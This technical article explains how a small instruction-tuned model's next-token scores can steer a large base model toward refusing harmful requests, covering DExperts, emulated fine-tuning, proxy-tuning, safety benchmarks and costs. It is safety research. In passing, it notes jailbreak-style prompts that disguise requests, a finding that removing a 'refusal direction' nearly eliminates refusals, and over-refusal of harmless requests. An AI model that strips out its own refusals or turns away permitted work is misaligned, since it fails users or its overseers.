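# Using a small aligned model to make a large base model refuse harmful requests during generation

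## Base models, refusals and next-token scores

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of documents, a stage they call pretraining. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but has had no dedicated training in following or declining instructions. Most models the public uses have had further training that makes them answer questions and refuse dangerous ones. Since 2021, researchers have looked for ways to get some of that behaviour without retraining the large model. They run a small, already trained model beside the large base model and use the small model's scores to adjust the large model's choice of each word. The large model's weights, the billions of numbers set during pretraining, do not change.

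### How a model picks the next word

Models work on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. For any stretch of text, the model computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

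Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats these steps until the model produces a special end token, which ends the reply.

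Two common ways to pick the next token are greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same reply. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. These can be adjusted by dividing all the logits by a temperature before the softmax. Low temperatures favour the most probable token, and near zero, sampling behaves like greedy decoding.

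Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. Adding a number $c$ to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds against each of the others by $e^c$. Suppose a toy model has three possible first words for its reply, "Sure", "I" and "The", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 2 to the logit of "I" raises its probability to 71% and lowers that of "Sure" to 26%. Greedy decoding now picks "I" instead of "Sure", so the reply can naturally continue as "I cannot" rather than "Sure, here is". A small change to one token's logit can change the whole reply because the model generates each new word from the text so far, including its own earlier words.

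### What later training adds

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a very large base model from Meta, adds "George W. Bush" and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the later training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

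That later training usually starts with instruction tuning. Developers continue next-token training on instructions paired with good responses, which teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Preference training comes next. People or other models compare whole responses to the same prompt, and the training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones and less likely to produce responses like the rejected ones.

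Refusals come from the same process. A refusal is a response that declines the request, often with a stock opening. For example, the tuned models in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reply "I can't fulfill that request" when asked for instructions for making explosives. A model can learn to refuse from example refusals, from comparisons in which the refusal was preferred, or both. It can also learn to refuse too broadly and turn away harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal.

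A model labeled "instruct" may refuse few harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a popular instruction-tuned model, complied with about 70% of the harmful queries in its benchmark. Anyone using a small model to make a base model refuse therefore has to check first that the small model itself refuses.

Tuning also improves a model in ways that size does not. In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) gave Google's Gemma 2 models grade-school maths problems with a bare instruction and no worked examples. The 27-billion-parameter base model solved 6.7%, its tuned version solved 85.4%, and a tuned model with only 2 billion parameters solved 63.8%. Some of that gap may come from maths learned during tuning. But the large base model probably did worse than the much smaller tuned one because it was failing to answer the question in the first place,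 which a small model might be able to fix.

### Why borrow refusals from a small model

The simplest reason is that the large model may have no tuned version. As Fei and colleagues point out, current practice requires separate training for every model size in every family, and a developer may release a large base model before its tuned version, or without one.

Aligning a large model is expensive. Fei and colleagues cite 11,776 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the preference-training stage of Tülu 3 405B, or about sixteen months on a single chip. But Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, at 147,000 chip-hours, around 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the model underneath it. An organisation that can pay for pretraining can generally pay for the rest, so the saving matters more to people who download a large base model that somebody else trained.

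Training a model further on medical, financial or legal text, as companies often do, can also undo its safety training, even when the text is harmless. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), who built a system called AlignBeam for this problem, cite earlier work in which as few as 100 harmless training examples substantially reduced refusals. A separate small model doesn't go through that further training, so it keeps refusing.

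Finally, some users have no access to the weights. If a provider returns only the next-token scores, changing those scores is about the only intervention left.

Chawla and colleagues found that a safety prompt slightly lowered the refusal rate of the base model Llama-3.1-8B, from 16.9% to 14.3%. Writing "refuse harmful requests" at the top of the prompt is simpler than using a small aligned model, but a base model has not been trained to obey such an instruction and may treat it as more text to continue.

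### What base models do with a harmful request

Measuring this requires fixed lists of requests. These are the test sets that appear most often in the research:

- ToxiGen is a large set of machine-generated statements about minority groups, which researchers use to see whether a model carries on in a toxic vein.
- AdvBench has 520 short, blunt demands for harmful help.
- HarmBench has a standard part with direct requests and a contextual part in which each request comes with background material.
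- Sorry-Bench spreads its requests (440 in the version that AlignBeam's developers used) evenly over many categories of harm.
- WildJailbreak wraps harmful requests in longer, disguised prompts of the kind people write to get around refusals.
- XSTest has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to stop a Python process, and 200 that really are unsafe.
- OR-Bench has harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals, with a "hard" subset of the worst offenders.

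Researchers score the responses in two main ways. The string-match refusal rate is the share of responses that contain a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" from a fixed list. Chawla and colleagues use a list of 22 phrases. The judge score is the share of responses that a classifier model rates as not harmful. Both scores have flaws, but the difference between them is informative here.

Chawla and colleagues ran two base models of the same size, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, without steering. All figures are percentages.

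| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B, string match | Llama-3.1-8B, judge | Qwen3-8B-Base, string match | Qwen3-8B-Base, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 17.5 | 52.5 | 91.9 | 95.6 |
| HarmBench, standard | 15.0 | 49.1 | 61.7 | 80.8 |
| HarmBench, contextual | 8.1 | 53.2 | 37.1 | 64.5 |
| Sorry-Bench | 10.9 | 34.9 | 39.5 | 55.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 13.3 | 21.5 | 16.1 | 27.6 |

Llama's AdvBench row shows all the things a base model can do. The judge rated 52.5% of its responses harmless, so in nearly half of cases it complied. Only 17.5% contained a refusal phrase. That leaves about 35% that neither refused in the usual words nor did any harm, and Chawla and colleagues put this down mainly to incoherent or repetitive text. So roughly one response in six was a refusal, one in three was rambling, and the rest gave the help requested. (Some of the rambling third may be refusals in unusual wording.)

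Qwen3-8B-Base refused 91.9% of AdvBench requests without any instruction tuning. Its refusal rate falls to 61.7% on HarmBench's direct requests and 39.5% on Sorry-Bench, and on WildJailbreak's disguised prompts it is less than three points above Llama's. These lower rates make it hard to accept Chawla and colleagues' description of the model as "already-aligned". Qwen seems to have learned to refuse requests that look like AdvBench. This is useful, and it leaves a steering method much less room to improve on that test, but it falls well short of what a carefully tuned model does.

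### Why some base models refuse

Base models refuse some harmful requests, although researchers used to assume that refusal came only from the later training. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and counted replies that opened with a refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% of the instructions on average, compared with 90% for their chat-tuned versions.

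The researchers also computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average internal activity on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Adding that direction to the base models' activity pushed refusals of harmful requests above 88%, and it also worked when the direction came from the chat-tuned version. Removing it from Qwen and Gemma nearly eliminated their refusals, so in those two models chat training had strengthened a mechanism that was already there. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to produce refusals by adjusting next-token scores, because a model with that mechanism mostly needs to be pushed towards refusing rather than taught how to refuse.

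Base models probably learned to refuse from chatbot text in their pretraining data. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, its transcripts, including refusals, spread across the web, and later base models learned from them. Developers have also added such material on purpose. Commenters on the post by Kissane and colleagues pointed to the technical report for Qwen2, an ancestor of Qwen3, which describes pretraining data that includes text written by earlier Qwen models and "high-quality multi-task instruction data". Google, by contrast, filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. If Alibaba prepared Qwen3's data as it did Qwen2's, that would help explain Qwen3-8B-Base's 91.9%, though this is an inference from the older model.

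Chatbot text in the training data can't fully explain these refusals, because LLaMA 1's web data predates ChatGPT and that model still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals differed in style. They were short and blunt, and under steering it often claimed not to understand or not to be able to help. One of the post's authors suggested in the comments that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that" are very common online. Pythia 12B, another model from before the chatbot era, refused 13% of the requests. When the prompt began with a short description of a chat between a curious user and a polite AI assistant, it refused 100%, again often claiming to be incapable of helping. The refusal rate can therefore depend heavily on the prompt, and Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much into exact rates for base models. The same caution applies to the percentages in the table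 above.

The best recent evidence comes from Olmo-3-7B, whose developers published its training data. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first few tokens of the base model's replies to XSTest prompts and let it write the rest. When replies started with "I'm sorry", the model refused safe and unsafe requests alike. When they started with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", it reasoned about the request and refused more selectively. Only 0.2% of its replies to unsafe prompts were then harmful, compared with 42.4% when replies started with a plain "Okay," on the same line.

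Wang and colleagues argue that a line break matters so much because each opening steers the model toward the kind of training document it appeared in. They showed this causally for mathematical reasoning by replacing "okay" with "chicken" in part of the training data and retraining the model, after which "Chicken" set off careful reasoning. The evidence for refusal is weaker. As the theory predicts, the "I'm sorry" opening moved the model's internal state closer to refusal text in the training data. But both versions of "Okay" moved it toward reasoning text, so that measure does not explain why one was so much safer than the other.

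Some developers now deliberately put refusals into pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added safety reflections to the pretraining text, and the share of successful attacks on the resulting base model fell from 9.89% to 2.92%, or to 1.01% in a second variant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added reflections based on a written set of principles to about a tenth of its documents. If these methods spread, knowing that a model is a base model will be less useful for predicting how it handles a harmful request.

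### The basic set-up

The target model is the large model whose output needs steering, and the anchor is the small instruction-tuned model that supplies the refusals. Both receive the same request and, at each step, compute scores for the next token. A fixed rule combines the two sets of scores. The software uses the combined scores to pick a token, then adds it to the text that both models read at the next step. Some versions add a third model, the anchor as it was before instruction tuning, and subtract its scores from the anchor's to isolate the effect of the tuning. In the simplest case, all the models share one vocabulary, so their scores line up token by token.

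## 2021–2023: Adding the difference between two small models

Researchers first subtracted one small model's scores from another's to stop text generators from producing insults. DExperts, which came out of the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI in 2021, steers a model with two helpers that share its vocabulary. One is an expert, trained on text with a quality the user wants. The other is an anti-expert, trained on text with the opposite quality. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, combine the three models' logits as follows:

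$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\left(z_t + w\,(z_t^+ - z_t^-)\right)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $z_t$, $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the logits of the steered model, the expert and the anti-expert. The number $w$ is the offset strength, which sets how hard the pair pushes. Adding to a logit multiplies a token's odds, so the same rule can be written with probabilities:

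$$\tilde P \propto P \left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{w}$$

This is a product of experts, a construction that Geoffrey Hinton introduced for other models around 2000. If the expert gives a token three times the probability that the anti-expert does, the token's weight is multiplied by three at $w = 1$ and by nine at $w = 2$. If both give the token the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the steered model's weight for it doesn't change.

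### What DExperts achieved

Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They made experts and anti-experts by training GPT-2 models of three sizes on online comments that people had labelled. The anti-experts were trained on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the experts on 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic.

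The test used 10,000 harmless sentence openings, with 25 short continuations generated for each at $w = 2$. Perspective API, a commercial classifier, scored the continuations for toxicity. The table gives the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations was rated toxic. It also gives perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a larger GPT-2 model. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

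| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert alone (774M) | 0.464 | 40.6 |
| GeDi, the best earlier method | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only (774M) | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| DExperts, 124M pair | 0.118 | 38.2 |
| DExperts, 774M pair | 0.128 | 32.4 |

The expert barely helped on its own. It had probably learned the general style of online comments as well as their politeness, and the anti-expert had learned the same style, so subtracting one from the other cancelled most of that style and left the difference in toxicity. The 124-million-parameter pair reduced toxicity slightly more than the pair six times its size, but its text was less fluent.

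Human raters saw a smaller effect. They compared single continuations from 120 prompts and judged DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. This is partly because most single continuations from either model are harmless, whereas a set of 25 is much more likely to include a toxic one. Training the pair takes little data, and DExperts roughly matched GeDi with about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training.

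Liu and colleagues also steered GPT-3 Ada, which they could access only through OpenAI's API. The API returned the 100 most probable tokens at each step, so they adjusted the scores of those tokens and ignored the rest. Toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111. The method therefore needs only some of the steered model's output scores.

The GPT-3 result is weaker evidence that small models can steer large ones, because the experts, at 774 million parameters, were probably larger than Ada, the model they steered. OpenAI never published Ada's size, but EleutherAI, an open research group, estimated it at about 350 million parameters by comparing its benchmark scores with those in the GPT-3 paper. The pair of 124-million-parameter models that steered GPT-2 Large is better evidence, because GPT-2 Large is about six times the size of each.

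Avoiding toxic words also differs from refusing a request. A steered GPT-2 can finish the same sentence with a milder word, but a base model that refuses has to start a different kind of text instead of fulfilling the request.

### Deriving emulated fine-tuning

The argument for DExperts rested on an intuition about which tokens the sum favours. Two years later, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) derived nearly the same sum from reinforcement learning theory in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. They also used a different pair of models, subtracting a base model from the ordinary chat model tuned from it, which removes the need to train a deliberately bad model. The difference captures whatever tuning changed, including any refusals it taught. They named the method emulated fine-tuning because it aims at the text a large base model would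 produce if it were fine-tuned.

The derivation treats fine-tuning as a trade-off. Let $r(x,y)$ be a reward, a number for how good response $y$ is as an answer to prompt $x$. Training looks for the model $\pi$ that earns the most reward on average without moving too far from the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

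The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model $\pi$ has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's responses, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used to build a popular training method. First define a new distribution by multiplying each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

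$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of the multiplied probabilities over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes them add up to 1. Some algebra then turns the quantity that training maximises into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. With $\beta = 1$, if the reward for a refusal is 2 points higher than for a compliant answer, ideal tuning multiplies the odds of the refusal against that answer by $e^2$, about 7.4.

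The same formula also runs backwards. Given a base model and its tuned version $\pi_{\text{ft}}$, solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect how the responses rank. Substituting the reward back into the formula for $\pi^*$ cancels the $\beta$ in the first term, leaving $\log(\pi_{\text{ft}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the implicit reward. A response has a high implicit reward if tuning made it more likely.

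Any tuned model has an implicit reward relative to its base, even if the developer trained it only on example answers and never used a reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives the same formula by treating the base model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence that updates it.

Up to this point the argument is bookkeeping. Putting the implicit reward back into the solution gives $\pi_{\text{ft}} = \pi_{\text{ref}} \times \pi_{\text{ft}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is true of any two language models. The real assumption comes in when Mitchell and colleagues swap in a larger base model:

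$$\pi_{\text{emulated}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_L(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_A(y \mid x)}{\pi_S(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_L$ is the large target model, $\pi_A$ is the anchor, and $\pi_S$ is the anchor before tuning. The result is the large model as it would be after ideal training on the small pair's implicit reward, which may differ from the model its developer would get by tuning it directly. For instance, if a small anchor fails to recognise a disguised harmful request, its implicit reward for refusing is low. The large model then becomes only slightly more likely to refuse, even if direct tuning could have taught it to recognise the disguise.

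In the reward view, the offset strength $w$ multiplies the implicit reward. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) note in *PoEM* that, for whole responses, this has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $w$, so $w = 2$ emulates training with half the penalty for leaving the base model. Mitchell and colleagues mix the implicit rewards of two anchors, one tuned for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, and let the user set the balance during generation.

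One obstacle remains, which is that nobody can compute $Z(x)$. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Mitchell and colleagues therefore apply the formula to one token at a time:

$$\tilde\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\pi_L(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\frac{\pi_A(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The new sum $Z_t$ covers only the vocabulary, so it is cheap. In terms of logits, the rule is

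$$\text{softmax}\left(z_L + z_A - z_S\right)$$

which is the DExperts formula with $w = 1$.

In January 2024, Liu, Han and colleagues published the same rule in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* under the name proxy-tuning, which has stuck. Alisa Liu, the first author, had also led DExperts. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) calls proxy-tuning "almost the same approach" as emulated fine-tuning. The two differ mostly in purpose. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to separate what a model learns in pretraining from what it learns in tuning, while the proxy-tuning team wanted a substitute for tuning large models and tested it on standard benchmarks.

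The proxy-tuning paper also regroups the sum as $z_A + (z_L - z_S)$. This version starts from the small aligned model's logits and adds the difference between the large and small base models, which represents the effect of scale. The output is identical under either grouping. The models need to share a vocabulary, but the large one can come from a different family.

### What the per-token approximation gives up

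Normalising at every token discards information about where a reply is heading. Hamidieh and colleagues give the exact relation between the whole-response formula and the per-token rule:

$$\pi_{\text{whole}}(y) = \pi_{\text{token}}(y)\,\frac{\prod_t Z_t}{Z}$$

Each $Z_t$ is the average of the ratio $\pi_A/\pi_S$ over possible next tokens, weighted by the large model's probabilities. It is high where the large model already gives high probability to tokens that tuning made more likely. The whole-response formula favors replies with high values of $Z_t$ along the way. The per-token rule divides $Z_t$ out at each step, so it doesn't raise or lower a token's probability based on what is likely to follow.

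A reply that starts with "I" might continue with "cannot" or "would". If tuning tripled the small model's probability for "cannot" and cut its probability for "would" to a tenth of what it was, and the large model gives "cannot" 10% and "would" 90% after "I", then $Z_t$ is $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 0.1$, or 0.39. The whole-response formula would cut the weight of replies that start with "I" to 39% at this step, because the large model tends to follow "I" with "would". The per-token rule makes no such cut, so in this example it opens with "I" more often than it should and then still has to shift the large model towards "cannot".

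If the large model and the small base model are the same, every $Z_t$ equals 1 at $w = 1$ and the approximation is exact, so the error comes from replacing the small base model with a different, larger one. Per-token scores may also reflect a little of what comes later in the response. *From r to Q* (2024) shows that a language model's logits can be read as estimates of the total reward that will follow each choice of token. But the small pair's estimates depend on how the small model would continue, and the large model may continue differently.

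Multiplying probabilities token by token can give different results from multiplying the probabilities of whole strings, and how much this matters depends on the task. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting probabilities to find people who were both. Multiplying token by token gave too little weight to "Carl Sagan" and too much to phrases like "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. As a check, they scored the same 200 completions under a single prompt that asked for a physicist and author. Those scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-string scores and 0.090 with the token-by-token scores.

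*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) provides similar evidence from tasks whose output must satisfy formal constraints. In every domain, uncorrected per-token sampling was significantly further from the whole-response product than methods that correct for the difference. The methods that came closest to that product also performed best.

Hamidieh and colleagues found almost no harm from combining models token by token. They trained copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on simple stylistic rewards, such as readability and vocabulary diversity, and combined two, four or eight of them. The per-token and whole-response distributions differed by 0.62 to 2.72 nats of KL divergence per 96-token response (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give). But correcting for this difference changed the combined reward by at most 0.03 standard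 deviations, and the corrected version was further from a directly trained model in all six settings.

Refusing is probably closer to the stylistic case, because a refusal is usually clear from its first words and requires less looking ahead than a program that must compile. Still, Hamidieh and colleagues combined models of the same size built from the same base, so their results don't show how large the gap becomes when a pair of small models steers a model ten times their size.

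### When refusal wins

For any two tokens, the proxy-tuning formula gives an exact condition. Let $R$ be a token that opens a refusal and $C$ one that opens a compliant answer. The normalising sum cancels when one probability is divided by the other, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\tilde P(R)}{\tilde P(C)} = \underbrace{(z_L^R - z_L^C)}_{\text{large model's log-odds}} + \; w\,\underbrace{\left[(z_A^R - z_A^C) - (z_S^R - z_S^C)\right]}_{\text{shift from tuning the small model}}$$

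The left side is the log-odds of refusing rather than complying. It equals the large model's own log-odds plus $w$ times the shift that tuning caused in the small model's log-odds. If the large model is more likely to comply than refuse, its own log-odds are negative, and refusal becomes more likely only if $w$ times the shift exceeds their absolute value.

In an invented example, the response has three possible first tokens. "Sure" begins a compliant answer, "I" begins "I cannot", and "other" stands for all remaining tokens.

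| Token | Large base | Small base | Anchor | Anchor minus small base | Combined logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| I | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | +4.5 | 5.5 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| other | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

In the large model, "Sure" leads "I", the start of a refusal, by 2 in log-odds. Tuning the small model moved its log-odds of "I" over "Sure" from −1.5 to 5, a shift of 6.5. Adding that shift to the large model puts "I" ahead by 4.5 and raises its probability from 0.09 to 0.98. With the offset strength $w$ reduced to 0.5, the shift is 3.25, which is still enough to put "I" ahead, with a probability of 0.68. Below about $w = 0.31$, "Sure" would stay ahead.

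If the large model favors complying much more strongly, with logits of 8, 1 and 2, then "Sure" leads "I" by 7, just over the shift of 6.5. The same anchor now raises the probability of "I" to only 0.38, while "Sure" has 0.62, so greedy decoding complies every time. Raising $w$ to 1.5 would take "I" to 0.94, but the stronger offset would also act on every other token in the reply and on every harmless request.

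The large model's size appears nowhere in the condition. Size matters only if it changes the margin, and a bigger model could have a bigger or a smaller one. An anchor's refusal rate isn't in the condition either. Suppose the small base model in the table already favoured refusing, with a logit of 4.5 for "I" instead of 0.5. The anchor would still refuse with a probability of 0.98 by itself, but the shift would shrink to 2.5 and the combined probability of "I" would drop to 0.45. The subtraction removes whatever the small base model already did. This could weaken the method for a family like Qwen3, where at least one base model refuses blunt requests before any tuning, although the large base model in such a family may need less of a push. (Averaging the two models' probabilities, as some later systems do, has no such subtraction.)

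A sentiment experiment in DExperts fits the condition well. It used the same expert and anti-expert, at the same strength, to steer GPT-2 towards positive text on different sets of prompts. On prompts that GPT-2 alone continued positively half the time, steering raised the positive share to 94%. The share reached only 36% on prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively in all 25 trials, probably because the pair had a larger margin to overcome. Using the anti-expert alone on these negative prompts gave 4%, which suggests that pushing a model away from one kind of text doesn't reliably move it to the opposite kind.

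DExperts would also fail on the first version of the worked example. To keep its text fluent, it limits the choice to the steered model's most probable tokens, enough to cover 90% of the probability, before adding the offset. "Sure" and "other" together cover 91%, so DExperts would discard "I" before using the anchor's score, and no value of $w$ could produce a refusal. Proxy-tuning, as Liu, Han and colleagues define it, avoids this by adding the offset across the whole vocabulary.

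Using the whole vocabulary is also risky because both base models estimate rare tokens poorly, and dividing one tiny probability by another can give a huge, meaningless ratio. Mitchell and colleagues tried a filter that applies the correction from the two base models only to tokens to which the anchor gives a high probability. Such a filter keeps the refusal token, since the anchor ranks it first. The filter made little difference to the helpfulness or accuracy of the replies, so bad ratios were apparently not a serious problem at $w = 1$.

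### The cost of running three models

Each new token takes one pass through the large model and one through each of the two small models. If the large model has 70 billion parameters and the small ones have 7 billion each, the small models add 20% to the weights held in memory, but more than that to the running time. In Mitchell and colleagues' tests, the tuned 70B model produced 9.3 tokens a second by itself and the 7B model 28, so a small pass took about a third as long as a large one. Running all three in turn gave about 6 tokens a second.

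Much of that time can be won back with speculative decoding, a standard way to speed up a large model with a small one. A language model can check a block of existing tokens in a single pass, although it has to write new ones one by one. For emulated fine-tuning the procedure is this:

1. The anchor writes a short block of tokens alone.
2. The large model and the small base model each read the whole block in one pass.
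3. The software computes the combined probabilities at every position and draws the token that the full method would have chosen there.
4. It keeps the anchor's tokens up to the first disagreement, puts the full method's token in that place, and starts a new block.

The shortcut does not change the final text. Mitchell and colleagues got the best speeds with blocks of eight tokens, which raised generation from 6.0 to 13.8 tokens a second on one set of prompts and from 6.1 to 15.1 on another, nearly 2.5 times as fast. Blocks of 16 were slower, presumably because the software threw away more of each block after a disagreement. The rates with eight-token blocks also beat the tuned 70B model's 9.3 tokens a second, but that model ran without speculative decoding, which would have sped it up too.

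The gain depends on how often the anchor and the full method agree. In Mitchell and colleagues' samples, they agreed on most tokens and differed sharply on a few. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) analyzed the general case in *Speculative Ensemble*. If a proposed token has probability $q$ under the small model and $r$ under the combination, the software accepts it with probability $\min(1, r/q)$ and otherwise draws a replacement from the tokens that are more probable under the combination than under the small model. They proved that this samples exactly from the combined distribution, and that the acceptance rate equals the overlap between the two distributions.

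In the worked example, the software would accept the anchor's first token 99.6% of the time with the first large model and 39% of the time with the one more likely to comply. The shortcut therefore saves the least time when the large model differs most from the anchor. Fu and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.11 to 2.23 times for contrastive decoding, which also subtracts a small model's logits from a large one's.

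## 2023–2025: Tests of the difference on larger base models

Proxy-tuning's first benchmark results came in January 2024. Liu and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 family, which has a base model and a chat model at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They steered the 13B and 70B base models at an offset strength of 1, using the 7B chat model as the anchor and the 7B base model as its untuned version. They compared the results with Meta's chat models of the same sizes.

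### Proxy-tuning Llama 2

The tests covered arithmetic word problems (GSM), open-ended requests (AlpacaFarm), toxic continuations (ToxiGen) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The AlpacaFarm score is the share of replies that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. All figures are percentages, and a lower score is better only for ToxiGen.

| Test | 7B anchor alone | 13B base | 13B steered | 13B chat | 70B base | 70B steered | 70B chat |
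|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, toxic replies | 0.0 | 70.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, wins | 82.5 | 2.1 | 83.4 | 87.3 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM, correct | 23.0 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 32.4 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 38.6 | 57.4 | 61.6 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 81.3 | 49.1 | 82.0 | 80.4 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

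ToxiGen is the only safety test here. Each prompt gives the model a list of hateful statements about one of 14 groups to continue. Liu and colleagues used 200 prompts per group and a classifier to label each reply as toxic or not. The base models wrote something toxic about 70% of the time, and the offset reduced that almost to zero. At least some of the new replies were refusals. Given a list attacking disabled people, the steered 13B model replied that it "cannot agree with or promote such harmful and discriminatory beliefs". So the shift from tuning a 7B model was large enough to overcome the tendency of a model ten times its size to continue the list.

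The result is weaker evidence about harmful requests. A reply passes if it isn't toxic, so a bland sentence scores as well as a refusal. Generation also stopped at the first line break, so the classifier scored one line at most. A compliant answer to a request for bomb-making instructions would be long, neutral in tone and technical, and a toxicity classifier might well pass it. The anchor itself scored 0.0%, so the test was too easy to show whether any refusals were lost in the transfer to the larger model. Liu and colleagues did not use AdvBench or any other dedicated list of harmful requests.

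Across the five scores, proxy-tuning closed an average of 91% of the gap between the base and chat models at 13B and 88% at 70B. The percentage varied widely between scores. Going by the table, at 70B it closed 53% of the gap in arithmetic, 65% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and 97% on AlpacaFarm. On open-ended TruthfulQA, the steered model beat the chat model, so proxy-tuning closed 121% of the gap, which raises the average.

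Steering a large base model with a small tuned model can also give worse results than using the small model alone. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 7B model trained on Python code, that model solved 68.9% of the problems in one coding test, while the 13B model it steered solved 65.7%. On a second test, the 7B model scored 53.6%, while the steered models scored 42.8% at 13B and 50.6% at 70B. A large base model adds its own tendencies along with its knowledge, so if it tends to comply with harmful requests, the combination could refuse less often than the small model alone.

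Researchers also steered GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI keeps private. The API returned only the five most probable tokens and didn't let users supply the beginning of a reply, so the method could adjust only one token. On multiple-choice questions about recent news, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. A refusal takes more than one token, so this access would not have been enough to steer a whole refusal.

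### Which words the offset changes

The steered models were more truthful than Meta's chat models on open-ended TruthfulQA, scoring 90.5% against 87.3% at 13B and 92.3% against 85.8% at 70B. The base models scored 56.9% and 60.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that retraining a model's weights may damage some of its knowledge, while steering leaves that knowledge intact. The steered models may also have scored higher by declining more often, because TruthfulQA counts a declined answer as true, though not as informative. But at 70B the steered model was only one point less informative than the chat model, so extra declining probably explains little of its 6.5-point lead in truthfulness.

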